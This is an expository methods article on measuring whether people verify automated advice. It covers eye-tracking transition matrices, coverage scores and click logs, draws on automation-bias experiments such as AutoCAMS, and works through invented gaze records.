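# Measuring verification of automated advice from gaze transitions between the advice and the raw data

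## Automated advice, raw data and what an eye tracker records

Automated decision aids raise alarms, suggest diagnoses and answer questions, and their users can often check this advice against the raw data it came from. Verification here means looking at the raw data before acting on the advice. An eye tracker, usually camera-based, estimates many times a second where on a display a person is looking. Researchers can use this record to tell whether the user looked at the raw data and in what order the looks came, and they can quantify that order in several ways.

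For example, an operator might work at a screen divided into quarters. A joystick task runs continuously in the upper right, where the operator has to keep a symbol lined up with a target that keeps drifting away. A message appears in the upper left, reporting that a gauge has entered its red zone and naming the button to press. The gauges are in the lower left. The operator can glance at them first, which means looking away from the target for about a second, or can simply press the button. The message is the aid output (A), the gauges are the raw data (R) and the joystick task is the competing task (T).

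### Errors of omission and commission

In *Automation*, a report on research for NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka used this set-up with 80 undergraduates. The fourth quarter of the screen held a map, the raw data for messages about the aircraft's position. Each participant worked through 100 events in eight trials of a little over eight minutes each. Half of the participants had the aid and half had only the gauges and the map. The aid gave no instruction on six events and a wrong instruction on six others. Participants knew from their briefing that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

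People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, compared with 0.18 of the same six for people without it. Participants followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Only one person followed none of them, and 23.1% followed all six.

An omission error is missing a problem because the aid failed to flag it. A commission error is acting on wrong aid output, whether the user never consulted the raw data or consulted them and followed the aid anyway. The tendency behind both, usually called automation bias, is to let the aid's output replace one's own search for evidence. The distinction matters when choosing a measure because different looks prevent the two errors. A look from the advice (A) to the raw data (R) can prevent a commission error, but in an omission error A is blank, so only an unprompted look at R would reveal the problem.

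Skitka's participants followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, even though they underestimated its accuracy. They believed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Their reliance was not foolish overall, since they responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100 with the aid and 83.68 without it. Someone who never checks a good aid is right most of the time but gets little warning when the aid is wrong.

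Complacency is an older and looser term from research on people who supervise automatic systems. It means monitoring the system less than the situation calls for. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is at the root of both. In their account, roughly, an operator with several things to do moves attention away from whatever the automation seems to be handling. This habit grows stronger while the automation works, because nothing bad happens. When the automation then fails, the operator has too little information about the raw data to notice, and makes an omission or a commission error depending on how the aid failed. In support, they pointed out that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and that experts show it as well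 as novices. The scene includes T because looking at the gauges would have almost no downside without a competing task.

Skitka's results only partly fit this account. If people with the aid were looking at the gauges less so that they could watch the target more, their tracking should have been better. Skitka found no significant difference in tracking, and people with the aid rated the work as no easier. But Skitka counted errors and did not record eye movements, so the results can't show where people's attention went. Skitka gave two possible explanations for the commission errors: people act before they have looked for other evidence, or they notice the other evidence and discount it. An error count can't distinguish between these, but an eye tracker can at least identify the cases in which the user never looked at R.

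The same arrangement occurs when the aid is a language model and the raw data are documents. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking such a model's answers about food science, warns that "evidence availability does not ensure scrutiny". It calls accepting or acting on incorrect output overreliance, which is roughly equivalent to a commission error. Asking users how far they trust the aid gives some information, but a researcher who wants to know whether they checked its advice needs a record of the checking. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI advice, participants who trusted the system more also agreed with it more (a correlation of 0.425), but trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement. Use of the evidence was associated with lower trust, and one participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

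### From eye movements to visits

The eyes move in jumps called saccades. Between saccades they stay nearly still for a fraction of a second, and a person takes in most visual detail during these pauses, called fixations. Software usually starts by dividing the raw recording into slow and fast phases, as Laborde, Roques and colleagues (2026) describe in *Vision toolkit part 3. Scanpaths and derived representations for gaze behavior characterization*. It groups the slow phases into fixations, each with a position and a duration, and treats the saccades as the links between them. The definitions of the two terms are not fully settled. Hessels, Niehorster and colleagues (2018), in *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?*, surveyed 124 researchers on how they define them, out of concern that loose usage was causing confusion. A study should therefore state the rule its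 software uses to decide when a fixation begins and ends.

The coordinates of a fixation have no meaning until the researcher marks out regions of the display, called areas of interest (AOIs), to which looks can be assigned. In *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6*, Hooge, Nyström and colleagues (2026) treat drawing AOIs as part of making a hypothesis measurable. They point out that two laboratories testing the same hypothesis with differently drawn AOIs may reach different results.

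For verification, the most important requirement is that A and R lie in separate areas. This is easy to get wrong. In *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings from a task much like the one above, with a tracking task, four gauges and an alarm light that was right 70% of the time. They drew one area around each task, so the light and the gauges beneath it shared an area. That suited their question of how people divide attention among tasks, but the analysis cannot register a look from the alarm light down to a gauge because the look stays within one area.

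If A and R are closer together on the screen than the eye tracker's margin of error, the tracker may also record a look at one as a look at the other. The flight-simulator experiment in *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences* (Fu, Peña and colleagues, 2026) used a tracker with a stated accuracy of half a degree to one degree of visual angle. At the experiment's viewing distance of about 65 centimetres, one degree covers roughly 1.1 centimetres of screen.

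Once the areas are defined, the recording can be written as a string of letters. Consecutive fixations on the gauges make up one visit to R, and a move from one area to another is a transition. *Preschoolers' early gaze exploration in virtual preschool classrooms* follows the usual procedure of collapsing consecutive samples in the same area into a single state, leaving a list of moves between areas. For example, T T T A R R R T becomes T A R T, which has four visits and three transitions.

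### Percent dwell time and its limit

The most common summary of such a recording is percent dwell time, the share of total task time for which the gaze rests in a given area. It leaves out the moves between areas. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, give the example of pilots who spend, on average, 30% of a flight looking at the primary flight display. Percent dwell time is easy to compute and to compare across people, and it shows how someone divides visual attention among sources, but it gives very little information about whether they compared one source with another.

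In an invented 20-second example, an alert appears at second 8, and only one of two users checks it against the gauges.

| | User who checks | User who does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alert | T 8 s | R 2 s, T 6 s |
| From alert to response | A 1 s, R 2 s, A 1 s, R 2 s | A 1 s |
| After the response | T 6 s | T 4 s, R 2 s, T 3 s, A 1 s, T 1 s |
| Dwell time on A | 10% | 10% |
| Dwell time on R | 20% | 20% |
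| Dwell time on T | 70% | 70% |

The user who checks reads the message, looks at the gauges, returns to the message, looks at the gauges again and only then responds. The other user reads the message and presses the button at once. That user's two looks at the gauges are routine glances, one before the alert appeared and one after the response, and the second look at A is to see whether the message has cleared. The two users have exactly the same dwell times, the same number of visits to A and to R (two each) and the same average visit lengths, and differ only in the order of their looks.

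One remedy is to compute dwell time only for the decision window, the interval from when the aid's output appears to when the user responds. This distinguishes the two users in the example, because the one who checks spends four seconds of the window looking at R and the other spends none. If R is too small or too far away to make out in peripheral vision, a user who never looks near it has almost certainly not read it. The remedy works less well for longer windows. If the user has half a minute to respond and glances at the gauges every ten seconds anyway, some of that routine scanning will fall inside the window and be counted as checking. Dwell time tied to the moment of an alert is also no longer plain dwell time. Mumaw and Billman list this measure separately, as event-triggered fixations, because percent dwell time does not preserve when each look occurred.

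### Measures that keep the order

Researchers dissatisfied with averages of this kind turned to measures that keep the sequence of fixations. *Gaze Information Channel in Cognitive Comprehension of Poster Reading* recounts an early case, in which Ellis and Stark divided a cockpit display of surrounding traffic into eight areas, tabulated airline pilots' eye movements among them, and calculated from the table how far each fixation depended on the one before. Lounis, Peysakhovich and Causse (2021) later objected, in *Visual scanning strategies in the cockpit are modulated by pilots' expertise*, that averaging over time loses the sequence in which pilots scan their instruments. Cui and colleagues added that dwell time cannot show whether an operator's scanning became more random or more predictable as the load increased.

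Much of this work is about how pilots scan instruments, and its results do not automatically apply to verification. Lounis and colleagues had their participants land by hand, without the autopilot. Fu and colleagues switched off the flight director, which gives the pilot steering commands, so that performance would depend on reading the instruments. Pilots in both experiments therefore had no aid output to verify. Fu and colleagues ask whether a pilot's looks form an organised "cross-check", but they use the word in its aviation sense, a continuous and logical scan of the instruments. Here it has a narrower meaning, a look at raw data that bears on a particular aid output before the user acts on that output, and a pilot can do one kind of cross-check well while neglecting the other.

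Three kinds of measure preserve the order in which a user looks at the areas. One is a transition matrix, a table of how often, or with what probability, the gaze moves from each area to each other area. The cell of most interest here is A to R. In the example above, both users leave A twice, and the user who checks goes to R each time, while the other never goes from A to R.

An entropy measure summarizes a gaze pattern as a single number, in bits. Gaze transition entropy (GTE) measures how unpredictable the next area viewed is, given the current one. Stationary gaze entropy (SGE) measures how evenly looks are spread over the areas, regardless of order.

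To count cross-checks directly, the researcher records, for each alert or recommendation from the aid, whether the user looked at the relevant raw data before responding. The cross-check rate is their number divided by a stated measure of exposure, such as the number of recommendations or the minutes worked.

All of these are proxies. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025) write in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* that attention is not directly measurable, so a study has to choose something measurable to stand in for it. Verification is not directly measurable either, if only because people can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

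A good proxy for checking has to rise when people check more. A user who consults the gauges on nine alerts out of ten should score higher than one who consults them on three, and a user who reads all the relevant gauges should score higher than one who glances at a single gauge. Information-sampling scores are attempts to define how much raw data makes a complete check. The proxy also has to stay unchanged when people look at the screen for reasons unrelated to checking, such as when they scan R routinely, glance at A to see whether a message has gone, or drift from A to R because the two are next to each other.

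The hardest requirement is keeping the measure comparable across conditions, because experimenters change them on purpose. If an aid starts issuing twice as many alerts, a user who keeps checking half of them will make twice as many moves from A to R per minute and will look more careful on a raw count. If the target in the tracking task starts moving faster, the eyes stay on T longer and all transitions become rarer, including those unrelated to the aid. A fall in moves from A to R could then mean that the user has given up checking or only that the user is looking around less.

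## Deciding what counts as a complete check

Before analysing any gaze, a researcher has to decide which raw data would confirm or refute each aid output, and during what period a look at those data counts as a check. To check a message that a gauge has entered its red zone, the user only has to look at the gauge. A diagnosis usually requires more data. Suppose an aid diagnoses a blocked supply valve as the cause of a falling oxygen level in a cabin. The oxygen level alone can't confirm this, because a leak in the supply tank would make it fall too. The user also has to look at the tank, which would be emptying if it leaked but would stay full if the valve were blocked.

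The list should therefore contain the readings that together rule out the other explanations of the alarm. Someone who knows the system can identify these readings by noting what each possible fault would do to each reading. It is best to do this before collecting data, since a list drawn up afterwards can easily end up matching where people happened to look.

Looks normally count only if they fall within the decision window, because earlier looks cannot be a reaction to the output and later ones come too late to prevent a commission error. Some cases need separate rules. A user who read the tank level two seconds before the alarm may remember it and have no reason to look again, but will be scored as not having checked. If the aid revises its diagnosis, the new diagnosis needs its own list and window. If the user first acknowledges an alarm and later orders a repair, the window should close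 at the repair order, because acknowledging an alarm does not mean accepting its diagnosis.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of the needed raw data that the user inspected during the window. If N is the set of items on the list and S is the set of items the user inspected, then

coverage = (number of items in both N and S) / (number of items in N).

Suppose a diagnosis requires the gauges for oxygen flow, oxygen tank level and nitrogen flow. A user who opens oxygen flow, nitrogen flow and temperature has a coverage of 2/3, because only two of those gauges are required. Opening the oxygen flow gauge again would not raise the score. A user who opens all seven gauges on the panel has a coverage of 1, the same as a user who opens only the required three, because coverage measures whether a check was sufficient, not whether it was efficient.

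A user with a coverage of 2/3 may still be unable to verify the diagnosis, because the unopened gauge may be the one that distinguishes a blocked valve from a leak. Two users can also have the same mean coverage but different numbers of complete checks. Suppose each receives ten diagnoses that need three gauges apiece. One opens all three gauges on eight diagnoses and none on the other two. The other opens all three on four diagnoses and two on each of the remaining six. Both average 80%, but the first user has made eight complete checks and the second only four. A study should therefore report the share of outputs with complete coverage alongside the mean.

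Whether a complete check is worth the time it takes is a separate matter, which depends on how reliable the aid is.

### AutoCAMS, a simulation that hides the raw data

Much of what researchers know about coverage comes from AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system that Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin has used in a series of experiments. The system regulates oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. A red master alarm then comes on and an aid displays a diagnosis, which the participant has to accept or reject.

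The simulation hides the raw data, which are tank levels, flow rates and a history graph for each of the five subsystems. Clicking on a tank, flow meter or graph reveals its reading for ten seconds, and the software logs the click. Meanwhile, the participant has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond quickly to an icon that keeps appearing at random, so checking competes with other work.

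The log yields two scores. Automation verification information sampling (AVIS) is another name for coverage. It is the percentage of the parameters necessary for verification that the participant opened between the master alarm and the decision to confirm or veto the diagnosis. Automation verification time (AVT) is the number of seconds between those two events.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) used both scores to test whether an early failure of the aid makes people more careful. The 88 participants were engineering students who had practised diagnosing the faults by hand and passed a test. The experimenters had warned them to cross-check every diagnosis. Half of them received a false diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave either 5 correct diagnoses in a row over half an hour or 20 over two hours, before giving everyone a false diagnosis at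 the end.

The researchers compared coverage in the two-hour groups, using only the faults that the aid diagnosed correctly. Participants who had seen the aid fail at the start opened 97.4% of the necessary parameters, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. The gap lasted throughout the session, even though trust ratings slowly recovered from the early failure.

Commission errors on the final diagnosis differed much more. Two of the 44 participants with an early failure (4.5%) accepted the false diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 without one (20.4%). Most of this difference came from the half-hour groups, where none of the participants with an early failure made the error and six of those without one did. In the two-hour groups, where the researchers had compared coverage, the counts were two and three. The early failure probably did make people less likely to accept a false diagnosis,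 but the experiment does not establish that the five extra points of coverage were the reason.

Verification time did not differ significantly between the groups. This is not very surprising, because the measure includes time the participant spends noticing the alarm, responding to the icon, recording the carbon dioxide level or hesitating. Someone who thinks for twenty seconds without opening any readings gets the same score as someone who spends twenty seconds reading them.

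Two years later, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) reported two experiments with AutoCAMS in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. The second has the same design, results and number of participants as the experiment just described and appears to be the same study, so a pooled analysis should count it only once.

### Necessary and relevant raw data

That article's first experiment was separate and had 56 participants, of whom 42 worked with an aid and 14 without. One version of the aid gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of actions to take, and the most automated version also carried out the repair once the participant had confirmed the diagnosis.

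Manzey and colleagues scored the same clicks against two lists. One contained only the parameters necessary to verify a diagnosis unambiguously, and the longer one contained all the relevant parameters, meaning any that were useful for checking it. Over three 40-minute blocks with a correct aid, participants opened fewer and fewer of the relevant parameters but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. This pattern fits learning which readings they could do without better than it fits growing complacency, since the check did not require the readings they dropped. A study that used only the longer list could not have shown this, and the decline would have looked like complacency.

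Coverage also fell as checks became more demanding, from 97.6% for faults that needed two parameters to 93.1% for those that needed three or four and 91.1% for the most complex faults. The most complex faults required two parameters and two interventions in the system, because only the system's reaction could separate two possible diagnoses. Most participants with the most automated aid opened the necessary parameters for these faults but tended to skip the interventions. An eye tracker would have recorded their looks but not the skipped interventions, so when a complete check includes an action, the list has to include that action and the study needs a log of control inputs.

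The same experiment gives another reason to be wary of verification time. Participants with the most automated aid took significantly less time than those who received only a diagnosis, although their overall coverage of the necessary items was not significantly lower. Manzey and colleagues took the shorter time as a sign that these participants accepted the diagnosis more readily. But timing continued until participants sent the repair order, so part of the difference may be because confirming a diagnosis takes fewer steps than finding the right order in a menu.

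*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), which describes an earlier AutoCAMS experiment, reported an average coverage of only 60% among 23 participants. The experiment scored clicks against the relevant parameters, counting from when the participant clicked to acknowledge the fault rather than from when the alarm came on. Its participants may well have checked less than those in the later experiments, but comparing 60% on one list of parameters with 93.5% on another can't show how much less.

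### When the aid gives no alarm

Coverage is undefined when the aid misses a fault, because no decision window opens. Bahner and colleagues therefore measured unprompted checking separately, as the number of readings a participant opened per minute during the two minutes before a fault. Participants who had seen the aid miss two faults in training opened 19.06 readings a minute, compared with 14.43 for those who had only heard that failures were possible. When the aid first missed a fault after training, 18.2% of the first group overlooked it, compared with 80% of the second, but the gap had almost disappeared by the second miss. The two groups did not differ in how thoroughly they checked the aid's diagnoses. A study that expects both omission and commission errors needs a score for each kind of checking, because one may change without the other.

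In some settings, the researcher can treat the absence of an alert as an output and list the raw data needed to check it. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, had 120 medical students enter prescriptions in a simulated system that sometimes raised an alert about a medicine. The students could open a reference page for each medicine, and the system logged which pages they opened and for how long. The medicine's page was the relevant raw data both when the system raised a false alarm about a harmless medicine and when it raised no alert about a dangerous prescription. Fewer students opened the page for the dangerous medicine when the alert system was on but raised no alert about it than when the system was switched off.

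### Errors after a complete check

Users can inspect everything on the list and still act on wrong advice. The final diagnosis in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment was false. They stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had decided whether to accept it, then asked which parameters the participant had opened and what those parameters had shown. Eleven people had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary parameters. The other five had, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was much lower. The fourth had opened two parameters, according to the log, but could not recall a critical relation between them. Only one of the eleven knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and that person could not explain why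 they had accepted the diagnosis anyway.

This splits commission errors into three types: incomplete checks, complete checks without awareness of what the data showed, and deliberate discounting of contrary evidence. The second type, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing", matters most for eye tracking because the gaze record of such a user may look just like that of a careful one. But the evidence for it comes from participants' recall, and a participant might have read the nitrogen flow correctly and then misremembered it in line with the diagnosis. Only four of the 77 participants who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling the readings, which seems a striking contrast with those who accepted it, but noticing that a reading contradicts the aid is also likely to make the reading easier to remember.

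The 2012 article's first experiment offers evidence that does not depend on recall. Eighteen of the 42 participants with an aid accepted its one false diagnosis, and 11 of the 18 had opened every necessary parameter. Coverage did not distinguish them from the participants who caught the error, but the time spent on each parameter did. People who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while people who missed it went through the readings at the same pace as on every earlier fault. The two groups had not differed in pace while the aid was right, so pace could not have predicted who would miss the error. People probably slowed down because they had noticed the contradiction, which makes slowing down a useful sign that the user has taken in the data.

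In the study by Bahner and colleagues, coverage was higher among participants who later caught the false diagnosis. They had opened 89% of the relevant parameters on the nine faults before any failure, compared with 49% for those who missed it.

| | Bahner and colleagues | Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | Reichenbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| List used for coverage | Relevant parameters | Necessary parameters | Necessary parameters |
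| Start of the window | User acknowledges the fault | Master alarm | Master alarm |
| Average coverage while the aid was right | 60% | 93.5% | 92.0% without an early failure, 97.4% with one |
| People who accepted the false diagnosis | 74% of 23 | 18 of 42 | 11 of 88 |
| Of these, people who had opened everything necessary | 20% | 11 of 18 | 5 of 11 |

The samples are small, but the pattern makes sense. Coverage predicts who will be misled by wrong advice when many people skip part of the check. Once training and warnings have raised nearly everyone's coverage above 90%, it varies little between people, and the remaining errors have more to do with how people process the information they open.

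Errors after looking at the right evidence also occur outside AutoCAMS. In the prescribing experiment, 45.9% of the students who opened the relevant page still acted on a false alarm, although students who did not open it were more likely to do so. Here the list had a single entry, a whole page of text, and a student could open the page without reaching the sentence that mattered. Lyell and colleagues also found that, when the aid was incorrect, students who acted on the false alarm spent 23.6% of their task time on reference pages, compared with 29.7% for those who did not. They concluded that verification is a matter of degree. A weakness of their time measure is that it fell from 33.6% to 19.5% when the number of prescriptions in a case rose from three to eight, even though the proportion of students who opened the relevant page stayed about the same.

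Inspection tasks, in which the raw data form a continuous image, produce a similar result. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 people search blurred pictures of circuit boards for defects, using the mouse to move a small window of sharp focus. Coverage was the share of the picture they uncovered. Half the participants worked alone, and the others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. Its marks were correct for three blocks of 80 boards, but in the fourth it missed five defects. Average coverage stayed between 87.5% and 92.0%, with no significant difference between the groups while the robot was reliable, and search times were also similar. But people who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five missed defects, while people who worked alone found 4.2. This difference is only modest evidence, because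 the test statistic (Z = −1.83) would fall short of the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. Still, like the AutoCAMS results, it suggests that people can keep looking through the data while paying less attention to it.

### Clicks, hovers and gaze

Hiding the raw data until the user clicks to see them makes the record easier to interpret than a gaze record, in which a look may be a routine glance, a tracking error or a pause on the way to something else. The nitrogen flow meter's position on the screen can't explain a click on it, and a participant who never clicked on it cannot have read it. But a click shows only that the reading was available. AutoCAMS displays it for ten seconds, during which the participant may be looking at the carbon dioxide entry field.

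Clicking also makes checking take more effort. A glance at an open gauge takes a fraction of a second and no planning, whereas a click requires moving the mouse to the right place and interrupting whatever the hand was doing. People might check less, or they might search more deliberately than they would at work. Coverage of 92% in a click-to-reveal task therefore can't be used to estimate how much the same people would check with gauges in plain view. Free viewing is closer to most real displays, but calculating coverage from gaze, unlike from a click log, requires rules for which looks count.

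Some designs are intermediate, such as the mouse-controlled window on the circuit boards, which Cymek and colleagues preferred to eye tracking partly because they wanted participants to feel less observed. *Applying the decision moving window to risky choice* describes another, which reveals information only where the eye fixates. This removes most of the effort of clicking, but people still cannot read an item without looking directly at it. A study can also track the eyes during a click-to-reveal task to record both which items were revealed and whether participants looked at them.

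Ordinary software already produces logs of this kind. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI chat systems and recorded what they did with the references, without giving any instructions about them. Hover and click rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering, which often brings up a short preview, and about 12% for clicking through to the source. Satisfaction with the answers was still high. The sample is tiny and the systems date from July 2025, but participants opened few of the sources even though their task was to assess accuracy.

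These rates do not measure coverage, however. Ouyang and Narechania caution that the cursor may not be a complete proxy for attention and suggest adding eye tracking, which would detect when a user reads a source's title in the text without moving the cursor to it. Even with eye tracking, researchers would still have to choose a denominator. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average, so someone who opened one reference for every answer would score about 11% if the rate were calculated per reference and 100% if it were calculated per answer.

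Checking an answer doesn't necessarily require opening all of its references, either. Suppose an answer makes two factual claims and cites eight sources, three of which support the first claim equally well and one of which supports the second. The list of needed raw data then has two entries, and any of the three sources satisfies the first. A user who opens one of those three and the source for the second claim has a coverage of 1 after opening a quarter of the references. Another user could open the other six and see no evidence for the second claim.

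## Building the transition matrix

Each row of a transition matrix stands for the area the gaze leaves and each column for the area it enters. The value in the cell from A to R depends on choices the analyst makes before and during counting, and an invented 60-second record shows how much. It comes from the display in the opening example, where A is the message, R the gauges and T the tracking task:

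T A R A T R T A R T A T A R A R T A T R T

Each letter is one visit. There are eight visits to T, seven to A and six to R, with 20 transitions between them.

### Assigning looks to areas

A matrix counts only moves between areas that the analyst has defined as separate. Suppose the analyst draws one area around each task, as Cui and colleagues did, so that the message and the gauges form a single monitoring area, M. The record shrinks to T M T M T M T M T M T M T M T, with seven moves from T to M and seven back. A user who read seven messages and never looked at a gauge would produce the same matrix, so the four moves from A to R cannot be recovered from it.

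Separating A from R takes more care when one screen shows both. Dill, Young and colleagues, in *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data During Conditions Conducive to Loss*, recorded 11 two-pilot airline crews in a NASA simulator and divided each pilot's main flight display into smaller areas. One contained the flight mode annunciator, a line of text that shows what the automatic flight system is doing. Others contained raw readings such as airspeed and altitude. In one scenario the radar altimeter failed and the automation changed mode, and only the annunciator and a small altitude figure showed it. On five flights, the monitoring pilot took more than 18 seconds to look at the annunciator. If a single area had covered the whole display, a look at the airspeed would have counted as a look at the annunciator.

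Sometimes the tracker cannot separate two areas. Dill and colleagues suspected that it had confused looks at the head-up display, a transparent screen in front of the windscreen, with looks through the window behind it, and suggested adding the two together. If the aid's output appears on such a screen and the raw data are outside, gaze direction alone will not show whether the pilot checked one against the other.

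The analyst also has to choose between fixations and raw gaze samples. *Using Markov Chains to Understand the Sequence of Drivers' Gaze Transitions* (Gonçalves, Louw and colleagues) used raw samples because fixation software often misses short glances at a car's mirrors. But raw samples also include saccades, the eye's rapid movements between areas. If a third area lies between A and R, a saccade across it may leave a sample or two there, and one direct move from A to R is then counted as a move from A to the third area and another from there to R. Requiring a minimum visit length removes these false visits, but it may also remove the brief glances that raw samples were meant to keep.

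### Merging looks into visits

If the analyst does not merge consecutive looks into visits, the matrix also contains self-transitions, where two successive samples or fixations fall in the same area. These fill the diagonal and are usually very numerous. *Analytical Techniques of Pilot Scanning Behavior and Their Application* (Harris, Glover and Spady, 1986) built its matrices from samples taken 30 times a second, and the diagonal cells were the largest.

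Suppose the seven visits to A in the worked record lasted one second each. At 30 samples a second, that makes 210 samples in A. Of these, 203 are followed by another sample in A, four by a sample in R and three by a sample in T. The probability of moving from A to R is then 4/210, or 0.019. If each visit lasted two seconds, the probability would fall to 0.010, although the order of visits would be the same. With fixations as the unit and three fixations per visit, it would be 4/21, or 0.19. With merged visits, it is 4/7, or 0.57, however long the user reads.

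Self-transitions carry information. Harris and colleagues used them to calculate dwell times. In *Gaze Transitions when Learning with Multimedia*, Krejtz, Duchowski and colleagues compared ways of teaching a puzzle, and the diagonal recorded repeated fixations on the same line of text. But a study of checking can report dwell time separately and leave the diagonal empty, so that each row describes only where the gaze went next. Probabilities with and without self-transitions are not comparable, so a paper has to specify which it reports.

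Merging the gauges into one area, R, loses information when a complete check needs several readings. A user who compares the oxygen flow with the tank level and a user who looks only at the flow both make one visit to R. Giving each gauge its own area preserves the difference, but the matrix grows quickly. Three areas have six possible moves between them, while A, T and four separate gauges have 30, and most of those cells will be nearly empty in a short recording. Keeping R as one area in the matrix and scoring coverage separately is often easier.

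### Off-area looks, blinks and lost data

People also look at places outside every area, such as a blank part of the screen or their own hands. Suppose that during one of the four moves from A to R, the user looks briefly at a clock on the wall. The analyst has three options:

- Give such looks an area of their own, O. The departures from A are now three to R, three to T and one to O, and the probability of going to R is 3/7, or 0.43.
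- Ignore the look and join the visits on either side of it. The probability stays at 4/7, or 0.57.
- Break the record at that point and count no move across the break. The probability is 3/6, or 0.50.

Giving off-area looks their own area is the most transparent option, and Krejtz and colleagues did this for the white space on their page. Ignoring these looks makes most sense when they are short and equally common in all conditions, which they may not be. In *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation*, Schnebelen, Charron and Mars (2021) recorded 12 people in a driving simulator. Looks outside the 12 named areas took up 1.5% of the time when people drove manually and 8.0% when the car drove itself, so deleting them would have removed about five times as much of the automated condition as of the manual one.

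Blinks and tracking failures are different because the analyst does not know where the gaze was. Blinks often coincide with moves between areas, so they are not random gaps. In one test that Harris and colleagues describe, pilots had to respond to a secondary display whenever they heard a beep. After responding, they typically blinked and then looked at the attitude indicator. Breaking the record at every blink would therefore tend to delete moves that the matrix should count.

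A reasonable rule uses both the length of the gap and the areas on either side of it. If the gap is as short as a blink and the gaze is in the same area before and after, the visit continues. If the gap is that short and the areas differ, the analyst counts a move. If the gap is long enough to hide a visit to another area, the analyst splits the record at the gap and counts no move across it, because a user whose gaze is lost in A and found in A a second later may have read a gauge in between. Repeating the analysis with a different cut-off shows whether the result depends on that choice. *Uncovering and Addressing Blink-Related Challenges* (Grootjen, Weingärtner and Mayer, 2024) compared ways of handling blinks across 11 public datasets and proposed a standard procedure. A study should also report how much data it lost in each condition, since a tracker that loses the eyes whenever people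 look down at the gauges will make them appear to check the gauges less than they do.

### Counting moves and normalising them

The worked record gives these counts:

| From | To T | To A | To R | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| A | 3 | – | 4 | 7 |
| R | 4 | 2 | – | 6 |

T has eight visits but only seven departures because the record ends in T. Raw counts depend on how long the recording is and how quickly the eyes move, so researchers usually divide them by a total. Dividing by the row total gives the probability of each destination once the gaze leaves an area. Dividing by the total number of transitions gives each type of transition's share of the total.

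| Move | Count | Row probability | Share of all transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T to A | 5 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 25% |
| T to R | 2 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 10% |
| A to R | 4 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 20% |
| A to T | 3 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 15% |
| R to A | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 10% |
| R to T | 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 20% |

Row probabilities come closer to measuring verification because they show where people look after reading the advice. Suppose the user also makes five routine trips from T to the gauges and back. These add ten transitions, so moves from A to R drop from 20% to 13% of all transitions, although the user treats the messages as before. The row probability stays at 0.57. Gonçalves and colleagues chose row probabilities for a similar reason, because the number of transitions varied between manoeuvres.

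Row probabilities can also mislead. If the five extra trips go from T to A and back, perhaps to see whether an old message has cleared, the row probability falls from 4/7 to 4/12, or 0.33, and the user seems to have become less careful. A row probability also doesn't show how often the user looked at the advice. It is 0.50 whether someone leaves A twice and goes to R once or leaves A 40 times and goes to R 20 times. For a user who never looks at A, the probability is undefined and should not be averaged in as zero. Reporting the number of departures beside each probability avoids most of these misunderstandings.

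Harris and colleagues divided each count by the total number of transitions between instruments, and often added the two directions together. In the worked record, the two-way link between A and R is (4 + 2)/20, or 30%. This combined figure is useful for deciding which instruments to place side by side, but as a measure of verification it mixes moves towards the evidence with moves away from it.

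The analyst must also choose whether to pool users' transition counts or average their probabilities. Suppose one user goes to R on 10 of 40 departures from A and another does so on 4 of 5. Pooling the counts gives 14/45, or 0.31, while averaging the two probabilities gives 0.53. The pooled figure mostly reflects the user with more departures from A. In a study that compares individuals or groups, each person should have a separate matrix.

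### Links that chance would produce

The method comes from research on cockpit instruments. *Human Visual Sampling Processes* (Senders, Carbonell and Ward, 1969) describes studies at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base between 1949 and 1954 that recorded which pairs of instruments pilots looked at in succession. The purpose was to place strongly linked instruments close together.

Senders and colleagues also describe a simple model of these links, in which the observer picks each next instrument at random, with a probability equal to that instrument's share of all fixations. Pilots don't really behave like this, but the predictions were close enough to links measured in flight to guide the layout of instrument panels. Ellis and Stark (1981), in *Pilot scanning patterns while viewing cockpit displays of traffic information*, found a similar result with airline pilots who were judging air traffic.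 The pilots' transitions were reliably more regular than chance, but predictions based on chance were still surprisingly accurate.

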